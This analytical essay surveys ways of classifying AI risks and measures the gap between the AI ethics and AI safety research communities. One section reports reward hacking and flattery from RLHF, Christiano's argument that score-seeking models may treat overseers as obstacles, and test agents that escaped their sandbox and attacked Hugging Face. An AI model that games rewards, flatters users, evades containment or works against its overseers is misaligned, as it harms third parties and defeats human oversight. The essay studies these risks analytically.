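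The gap matters because a remedy for accidents can make attacks worse. Soares and colleagues wanted a machine that accepts correction and shuts down on command. Such a machine is safer in a responsible laboratory, but a dictator could also use it as an obedient soldier. Existential risk includes both machines that escape control and machines that obey someone who would misuse them, so a funder who supports "work on existential risk" could reduce one danger and increase the other.

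Avin's slides also illustrate that the severity of an accident can have little to do with its cause. In one scenario, a technology company trains a program to assign computing jobs to its machines and rewards it for finishing high-priority jobs quickly. The program works well in tests. Months later it runs short of memory, and an engineer removes the fixed limit on its capacity. A feedback loop then leads the program to create more and more high-priority jobs of its own. The damage depends mainly on how many computers the program can reach, not on the kind of mistake the engineer made.

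### Orphaned risks

Other dangers dropped out of the discussion because they fell between the standard examples. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that public debate centred on either mild risks such as unemployment or extinction caused by a superintelligent "paperclip maximizer". They called many of the remaining risks "orphaned", meaning that they had once been described but researchers no longer discussed them. They suggested that some risks are more fashionable than others and that some are neglected because of conflict between groups of researchers, but they did not test either explanation.

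Their own classification has two dimensions. The first is the power of the AI, from current narrow systems to one that rules a galaxy. The second is who or what causes the harm, which might be a person who makes a mistake, a terrorist, the AI itself or several parties whose actions combine badly.

One risk that fitted neither category was a computer virus that used narrow AI. Such a virus could read a victim's email and imitate the victim's correspondents, for example by offering a new version of an article they had been discussing. It could spread to many kinds of machine without general intelligence. If it reached the controls of nuclear weapons, a few infected systems might be enough to cause a global catastrophe. If it reached billions of autonomous robots, it might cause human extinction.

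Turchin and Denkenberger thought this threat would grow if superintelligence took longer to arrive, because there would be more dangerous hardware to infect. They also thought that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends mainly on people.

Another neglected case is the person who accepts a small chance of disaster for personal profit, such as the owner of an AI company who puts profit before safety. Each may consider the gamble reasonable but forget how many others are making it. If 20 companies each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

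1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Turchin and Denkenberger restricted their classification to human extinction and the end of civilisation, which leaves out Bostrom's permanent surveillance state. They also said they would not discuss technological unemployment, yet their table of catastrophes has an entry for "AI-driven unemployment".

### One fault at two scales

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Paul Christiano helped invent. People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. However, a highly rated answer may not be helpful.

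Suppose someone shows a chatbot a bad business plan, and people rate each answer by averaging its usefulness and its pleasantness. Honest criticism might score 9 for usefulness and 3 for pleasantness, giving a rating of 6. Praise might score 4 and 10, giving a rating of 7, so training would favour praise. Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

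By Bostrom's test, flattery is about as serious as a stolen car, but Christiano traces a possible AI takeover to the same cause as flattery. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) contains three public lectures he gave in Toronto in November 2026, with a summary. According to the summary, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano then argues, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), that a system may come to treat restrictions, and the people who impose them, as obstacles to its goal.

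Part of this happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fakti, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's explanation that the agents were cheating to get a good mark.

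The summary of his lectures compares the incident to a takeover attempt with two main steps missing. The agents did not treat people as obstacles, and they did not aim for complete control. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano had earlier described the harm from this and similar events as "very small-scale". He added that more powerful systems with broader training might do something irreversible.

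The missing steps are large. An agent that wants a high score may need only to change the score, and then it has no obvious use for the rest of the world. Christiano's argument requires the agent to expect that people will discover the change and reverse it. That is a reasonable concern about a capable system, but the incident is much better evidence of cheating and coordination than of a desire to take control. Even so, a developer who found a way to reward real help instead of high scores would reduce both flattery and the danger of a takeover.

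Christiano's dates fit the old categories as poorly as his account of the cause does. He told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He said he had no quantitative model and that any figure was a subjective opinion. He would expect something like a coin flip if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way, but he hoped the probability was much lower because they would not do so. Infobae reports that in September he had put the chance at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

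Such estimates may be badly wrong, but a researcher who accepts them cannot sensibly call this existential risk "long-term".

### Liability for loss of control

Discussion of liability has also extended from non-existential to existential risks. In 2016, the standard examples were self-driving cars and a faulty robot nanny. Ten years later, American legislators were considering liability as a way to prevent the loss of control over advanced AI.

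Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported in September 2026 on a proposed "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and companies to be able to challenge those decisions in federal court. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) described a separate discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, which would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face seems to be such a third party. Neither proposal was law by early December.

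The economic argument for liability is the same as for cars. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and reduces the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point. It prevents an expected loss of $20 million, so it is worth taking. But a company has little financial reason to take the precaution unless it is liable for the accident.

This argument weakens as the harm grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the two expected losses are:

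loss to society: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

loss to the company: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

The company would therefore have a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the risk justifies. After human extinction, nobody would be left to sue it. Liability works best for accidents that are serious but survivable, and if Christiano is right about their cause, making companies pay for those accidents could also reduce the chance of a much worse one. A legislator who treated liability as a remedy only for non-existential risks would probably overlook this use.

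### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

Well before Christiano's lectures, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), who worked on both kinds of issue, had criticised the division by time. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, they collected definitions of the two terms and found that even a single writer might use different criteria for each. In a 2017 guide, for instance, Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or mostly, when AI is much more advanced. A problem that existing kinds of AI will first cause in ten years fits neither definition.

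Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone separated four questions that the terms combine:

- *Capabilities*: does the research concern current AI or much more advanced AI?
- *Impacts*: does it concern immediate effects on society or effects far into the future?
- *Certainty*: are the issues well understood or speculative?
- *Extremity*: does it cover impacts of every size or give priority to very large ones?

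Each answer is a point on a scale. The first two scales form a chart on which Prunkl and Whittlestone placed several research groups. They put the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of existing systems, in the corner for current AI and immediate effects. Their own work was mostly in the area for current or fairly near AI with medium- to long-term effects, because others had neglected it. One question in this area is whether applications that need large amounts of personal data are permanently changing what people expect to keep private. Another is whether unfair decisions by current programs could make inequality irreversible. Neither question fits a two-way division, because the technology is near-term and the effects are long-term.

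Certainty and extremity explain more about why researchers choose their subjects. Andrew Ng appealed to certainty in his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, while Open Philanthropy chose advanced AI partly because of the number of people it could affect. The two aims conflict to some extent, since the largest possible harms are often the least understood. People may also disagree for moral reasons that the four scales do not measure. Someone who thinks the worst-off deserve priority may work on social justice whatever they believe about superintelligence.

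The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'* recommended focusing on a middle period, 5 to 15 years ahead. This was meant to avoid both sides of the Collingridge dilemma: a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is new and hard to change once it is established. The advice was sensible at the time, but it still sorts problems by when they are expected to arise. If Christiano's forecast is right, the most extreme danger could arrive before the middle period begins.

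### Sorting by cause and by subject

In the largest attempt at a new classification, *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched for existing taxonomies of AI risk, copied out every risk they listed and sorted the results. By March 2025 the database contained 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Slattery and colleagues produced two classifications because some documents classified causes and others kinds of harm.

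The causal classification sorts risks by cause, intent, and timing. The documents attributed 39% of the risks to human decisions and 41% to AI systems. They presented 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 13% before an AI's deployment and 62% after it. The remaining risks in each case, including 31% for intent, were unclear or classified some other way.

The other classification has seven domains, which divide into 24 subdomains:

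| Domain | Share of risks | Share of documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% |

Unfair discrimination, which barely appeared in the surveys of 2015 and 2016, is mentioned in 63% of these documents, and AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes is mentioned in 48%. These two standard worries are both well covered, but the processes that connect them are covered less. Only 21% of the documents mention competition between AI developers or states, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on such competition, and only 5% mention risks from many AI systems interacting. The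 average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all.

These figures measure how often writers list a risk, not how often it happens or how much harm it does. A document that divides toxic language into ten types adds ten entries, while a document that treats human extinction as a single risk adds one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments that Yoshua Bengio chaired, sorts risks into only three groups. Malicious use covers crime and fraud with AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The first two groups match Avin's columns, and the third covers harms that no single fault or attacker causes.

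### Four risks under three schemes

The schemes give quite different descriptions of privacy, job loss, autonomous weapons and loss of control. Prunkl and Whittlestone did not rate all four risks themselves, so the first column below applies their questions:

| Risk | Four dimensions | Domains | The 2026 report's groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Current AI; immediate effects that may last; well understood; usually limited in scale | Privacy and security, or misuse if a government is spying on people | No separate heading |
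| Job loss | Current and advanced AI; effects over years or decades; uncertain; possibly very large | Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Systemic risks |
| Autonomous weapons | Current and advanced AI; immediate deaths and possible later wars; partly understood; any scale | Misuse, or system failures if a weapon hits the wrong target | No separate heading |
| Loss of control | Advanced AI; permanent effects; speculative; extreme | System safety if an AI resists people, or human-computer interaction if people hand over decisions | Malfunctions |

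Of the three schemes, only the four dimensions record how severe and how lasting a harm might be, but they leave out who causes it. An accidental leak of medical records and a secret police file might have the same profile, although better security would prevent the first and help protect the second. Job loss is also hard to place on the scales, because a temporary rise in unemployment would begin the same way as the permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

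Slattery and colleagues' domains make intention and subject clearer but do not show how severe a risk is. One subdomain, on the loss of human agency, covers both a person who becomes mentally lazy through relying on a chatbot and a society that lets machines make its most important decisions. Their question about timing separates risks before and after deployment, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face harmed an outside company while they were still being tested.

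The 2026 report's groups suit Christiano's argument better, since cheating for a high score is a malfunction whether the system flatters one user or resists all of humanity. But the report puts job loss and loss of control in different groups, although Kulveit and colleagues' argument links them. The 2025 edition gave privacy its own heading among the systemic risks and classed bias as a malfunction. The 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, so older harms are less visible even where they continue.

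A list that treats autonomous weapons only as a form of misuse can obscure other risks they pose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes them as a route to gradual disempowerment, in which commanders replace human operators because AI is faster and perhaps cheaper, until operations become too complex for anyone to supervise. Human control has helped prevent nuclear war in the past, and it is uncertain whether an AI could disobey an order as a person can. The paper suggests, unusually, that each country should insist that its *enemies* keep people in charge of their weapons.

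All three schemes describe risks one at a time, so none can represent how distrust, unemployment and a cyberattack combine in Kasirzadeh's scenario. She calls the general difficulty "the risk fragmentation problem". She proposes that separate bodies monitor particular sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do, while a central authority oversees the most advanced AI. This would help only if the monitors could recognise a dangerous combination in time, and Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie.

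## How far the two research communities grew apart

Seth Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described two factions of AI experts, "presentists" and "futurists". Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, one of the small organisations that Larks had recommended to donors. Other researchers later tried to measure how far apart AI ethics and AI safety were. Their results differ widely, largely because each study set the boundary between the two fields differently.

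### Presentists and futurists

Presentists held that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists held that it should go to AI that might one day transform the world. Baum noted that some experts accepted both claims. The quarrel began when one side called the other's subject a distraction, as Crawford had in the *New York Times*.

Baum found two kinds of futurist. Some wanted to build a machine with general intelligence and accepted that their work might have little practical use for years. Others started from the ethical view, which Bostrom shared, that future lives count as much as present ones. They weighed AI against nuclear war and climate change more than against biased risk scores. Baum thought this explained why the faction attracted so many philosophers and cosmologists.

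Most AI researchers focused on present-day AI, partly for professional reasons. Early predictions of human-level AI had failed, and researchers who raised the subject again risked their reputations. Most also considered ideas about future machines untestable and therefore poor science. Those who cared about AI's social effects found a ready audience, since politicians and the public were also more interested in present problems.

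As Baum pointed out, the principle that everyone's life counts equally is a reason to oppose racial bias, but it can, ironically, also lead a futurist to ignore that bias if its effects will fade within a few generations.

He also compared the dispute with one in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Cynthia Selin had found in a 2007 study that most researchers in that field wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than to more dramatic long-term possibilities. The comparison suggests that the split in AI came more from the pressures on any young science with a spectacular imagined future than from AI itself.

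Baum based his account on reading, observation and his dealings with both factions, and did not count the members of either. His presentists were also a much wider group than the AI ethics community. They included Andrew Ng and Kate Crawford, as well as many engineers who thought the social effects of AI were someone else's responsibility.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for the division in lists of authors. They collected 102,329 papers that 12 conferences had published between 2020 and 2025. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these down to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics. The search used 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "racial bias". These keywords also gave each paper a score:

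score = safety keywords matched ÷ all safety and ethics keywords matched

2,874 papers scored 1 ("pure" safety), 2,959 scored 0 (pure ethics) and only 609 scored in between (mixed). Each author also received a score, derived from their papers in the same way.

Among researchers with at least two papers, 83.1% of the pairs who had written a paper together were on the same side. The figure would be about 50% if the two sides were about equal in size and people ignored sides when choosing co-authors.

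The gap looks less clear given that 2,328 of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers (51%) were mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned some of these mixed authors to a side when they calculated the 83.1% figure, but they do not explain how. A count of only pure authors would have found no links between the two sides, because a paper by a pure safety author and a pure ethics author would need to score both 1 and 0.

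The method also produces some separation automatically, because a joint paper affects the score of everyone who wrote it. Suppose that all researchers write three papers, toss a coin to choose safety or ethics for each one, and belong to the side with more of their papers. Two of them have written one safety paper together. Each is on the ethics side only if both of their other papers are about ethics, which has a probability of 25%. If those other papers have different co-authors, the chance that the two end up on the same side is:

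0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

Nobody in this example prefers either subject, yet the result is well above 50%. Roytburg and Miller checked their findings against networks with randomly shuffled labels or randomly rewired links. Neither check removes this effect, because both break the connection between people's labels and the papers they wrote. Some of the gap is probably still real, since 83.1% is much higher than 62.5%.

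The choice of keywords also affects the results. "Explainability" was a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics one, so a paper on why a program rejects loan applicants could count for either side, depending on its wording. When Roytburg and Miller tried the keywords on 225 papers they had sorted by hand, the false positive rate was 41% for the safety list and 56% for the ethics list. They added the language model to remove irrelevant papers, but still used the keywords to assign papers to a side. Many safety keywords, such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), concern current systems. The study may therefore have separated technical from social research more than existential from non-existential risks.

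Roytburg and Miller also measured how many pairs of researchers are connected through a chain of co-authors:

| Maximum steps in the chain | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

An ethics researcher is more likely to be connected within five steps to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. The share of ethics-safety pairs connected this closely is still lower than the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the labels were random, so there is some distance between the sides. But the ethics side looks more like scattered teams than a closed group.

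They also warned that the connections between the sides depend on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest routes from one side to the other, and this share fell to zero when the researchers removed the 100 best-connected authors from the network. However, with randomly shuffled labels the share was 52.9%, and it also fell to zero after the same removal. Most of this fragility comes from a few people writing papers with many others, so it is weak evidence of a split between safety and ethics in particular.

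### What counts as AI safety

Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who described accumulative existential risk, reached almost the opposite conclusion about AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They found it to be a broad field that grew out of ordinary engineering. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers. They found 2,783 papers and kept the 383 that had a clear interest in making AI safe.

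Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier that makes mistakes because some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and included papers on corrigibility and the few that discussed existential risk directly. They concluded that associating AI safety mainly with existential risk is misleading and may drive away researchers who do not share that concern.

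The review's search terms made this result likely. "Robust" is a common word in statistics, and an engineer who makes a classifier robust to bad labels may have no connection with people who call themselves AI safety researchers. The review also left out online forums and most preprints, where people who worry about existential risk publish much of their work. It had no separate sample of AI ethics work, so it could not measure a gap between AI safety and AI ethics.

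A still wider definition of AI safety would make the gap disappear. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider defining it as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. An audit of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage program would then be safety research, as would most of AI ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

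In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) started from a community instead of a vocabulary, studying people connected by ideas about existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority). They looked at four of the community's activities: online forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

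They introduce the community with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a reading group that discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, then follows the online forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in the evenings. Each step makes the next more likely, and together these steps spread the community's ideas through companies, universities and government. Money also helped, and in 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many such projects until his exchange went bankrupt.

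This account explains how a group can become close-knit and influential, but gives no figures for how closed the group is. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth. Ethics researchers have their own conferences, jargon and friendships, and a similar study of them might have found much the same. By selecting people who shared an interest in existential risk, Ahmed and colleagues made AI safety look far more unified than it does in the 383 papers.

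Even so, other writers have had similar concerns about the community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside universities, and may have lost some strengths of academic life as a result. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that too many people in the field may come to think alike, and that researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation. It proposes that they share their materials and the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

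### Papers that ignore the other side

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sampled papers from both fields and classified them mainly by source. The ethics sample was 1,775 papers from FAccT and AIES, the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no equivalent conferences, so they assembled 1,780 papers from their earlier collection and the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

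A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The first was for how seriously the paper engages with the other field's arguments, and the second for how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counted as high. This produced four groups:

| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
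| Bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

More than 95% of the papers engaged little with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to it. Open attacks were rare on both sides, although ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be classed as confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%).

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores measure only whether a paper discusses them. A paper on noisy training labels gets the lowest engagement score because the subject never comes up. Most papers in any science ignore most other subjects, and without a comparison, such as how often papers on computer vision discuss robotics, it is hard to know whether 95% is high.

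The counts for the smaller groups are also uncertain. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, their scores at first matched the language model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores. They checked just 100 of the papers that the model had marked as disengaged, so they may have missed some papers that belong in the smaller groups.

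About 30% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers, the two rarer kinds, dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. The two fields seem to engage with each other most often over whose values an AI should follow. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with a model's resistance to attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers covered. Papers that engaged with the other field tended to mention discrimination as a harm more often than disengaged papers did and to offer fewer methods for reducing it, but these differences were not statistically significant.

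### Caricature and real hostility

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The letter received more than 30,000 signatures and angered many people who worked on AI policy. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) responded to the argument that followed. It describes two stereotypes. One is a person who cares about bias and inequality, sees these as social problems and thinks recent progress in AI is overhyped. The other is a person who cares about human extinction, sees it as a technical problem and believes the hype.

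The essay calls this division a caricature and lists seven questions on which people disagree, such as whether uncontrollable AI could cause extinction, whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work, and whether companies benefit from talk of existential risk. Seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 combinations of answers, and the stereotypes cover two. Answers to some of the questions probably go together, so the real variety is smaller, but the large number of mixed authors in Roytburg and Miller's data still fits the essay's view better than it fits the idea of two camps.

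But the essay also contains signs of hostility. It withholds some of its references and the names of people who commented on drafts, because the subject was too sensitive. It reports that safety researchers had gone to ethics conferences and asked people directly why they dismissed the danger of uncontrollable AI. This may be normal among safety researchers, but the ethics researchers felt interrogated. Some of them had struggled for years to get funding, or had lost their jobs after raising concerns about their employers' systems.

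The mathematician Olle Häggström took the hostility more seriously. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) begins with Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety. Aaronson had assumed that AI ethics and AI safety were more or less the same thing, then discovered that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström thought this was exaggerated but had a good deal of truth in it.

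He found that demands for the other side to keep quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, usually in the form of the distraction argument, though he had expected equal hostility from both sides. Safety researchers almost never complained to him about ethics research, only about being told to stop their own work. The later count of confrontational papers is consistent with what he found.

Häggström says his sympathies are with the safety side, which probably affected what people told him. Counting attacks also misses other kinds of disrespect. A researcher who thinks bias is a minor problem can simply ignore it, and some ethics researchers complained of this. Häggström also thought the conflict is hard to understand without considering a third group, the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

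### What cooperation would cost

Baum had proposed a different division, between "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who cared about society could then work together to persuade other AI researchers to care too. He recommended technical work that helps with both current and future systems, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which both presentists and futurists had praised. He also thought rules for current AI would bring experts into government, where they would be useful later.

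Under Baum's plan, intellectualists would give up the idea that social effects are not their responsibility, and futurists would talk mostly about near-term AI, because more people are interested in it. Presentists seem to give up the least, little more than their complaints about futurists. However, Baum hoped that some presentists who began to think about ethics would come to care about future generations, as many futurists had, and a presentist might reasonably see that as an attempt at recruitment.

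In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division a mistake and wanted researchers to pay more attention to the connections between the two sets of problems. This would mean giving up a convenient division of labour. Someone who audits a mortgage program and finds that it lacks transparency, for example, would also have to ask whether the same flaw would be dangerous in a more capable system. Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales, published the following year, made such connections easier to describe.

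In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued that the two communities could work together without agreeing on principles. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people with different principles support the same decision. For example, a civil rights lawyer might want independent audits of AI to uncover discrimination, while a safety researcher might want them to uncover dangerous abilities. Both can support a law that gives auditors access to the systems, as long as neither insists that the other share their reasons. Their different priorities become a problem again when the auditors have 100 hours and must decide how many to spend on each issue.

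Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), wanted to separate the assessment of a risk, such as how likely AI is to escape human control, from its politics, such as who benefits when people talk about it. Critics of AI companies would have to stop treating a company's interest in a warning as proof that the warning is false, and people who fear extinction would have to accept that their warnings can be useful to companies even if the danger is real. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that some ethics researchers wanted this second concession before they would cooperate.

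The separation is sensible but hard to maintain. Anyone assessing a risk must decide what counts as a harm and whose evidence to trust, and AI companies control much of the evidence about their own systems.

### Joint work in 2025 and 2026

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body founded to bring the two fields together, is the clearest attempt to put these ideas into practice. Roytburg and Miller, whose study was published by its second conference in 2026, welcomed the conference but complained that calls for papers, including its own, still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They wanted events that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. Researchers would lose some freedom to choose their collaborators, and the security of being judged only by people with similar training.

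Joint research remained rare. Of the 59 bridging papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found, 38 came from the safety sample and 21 from the ethics sample. Their figures combine papers from many years, up to July 2025, so they cannot show whether any of the proposals had an effect.

Audits, which suit Stix and Maas's approach, were one missed opportunity for the two communities to cooperate. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers discussed the knowledge and legal powers that public oversight needs, but only one of the 21 ethics papers did. It is surprising that so few ethics papers discussed this, because accountability has been central to AI ethics for years.

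The debate over open models is harder to settle by agreeing on a policy and leaving the reasons aside, because the two communities' reasons support opposite policies. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run or change it. Safety researchers worry mainly about misuse, which is a reason to restrict access. Ethics researchers worry more about who controls AI and who can afford it, which is a reason to allow access.

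Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also want the two fields to study how their remedies interfere with each other. For example, methods that make a language model less toxic can make it more biased against marginalised groups, and a 2021 proof shows that making a learning system both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. An engineer who works on only one of these goals may not notice the damage to the other.
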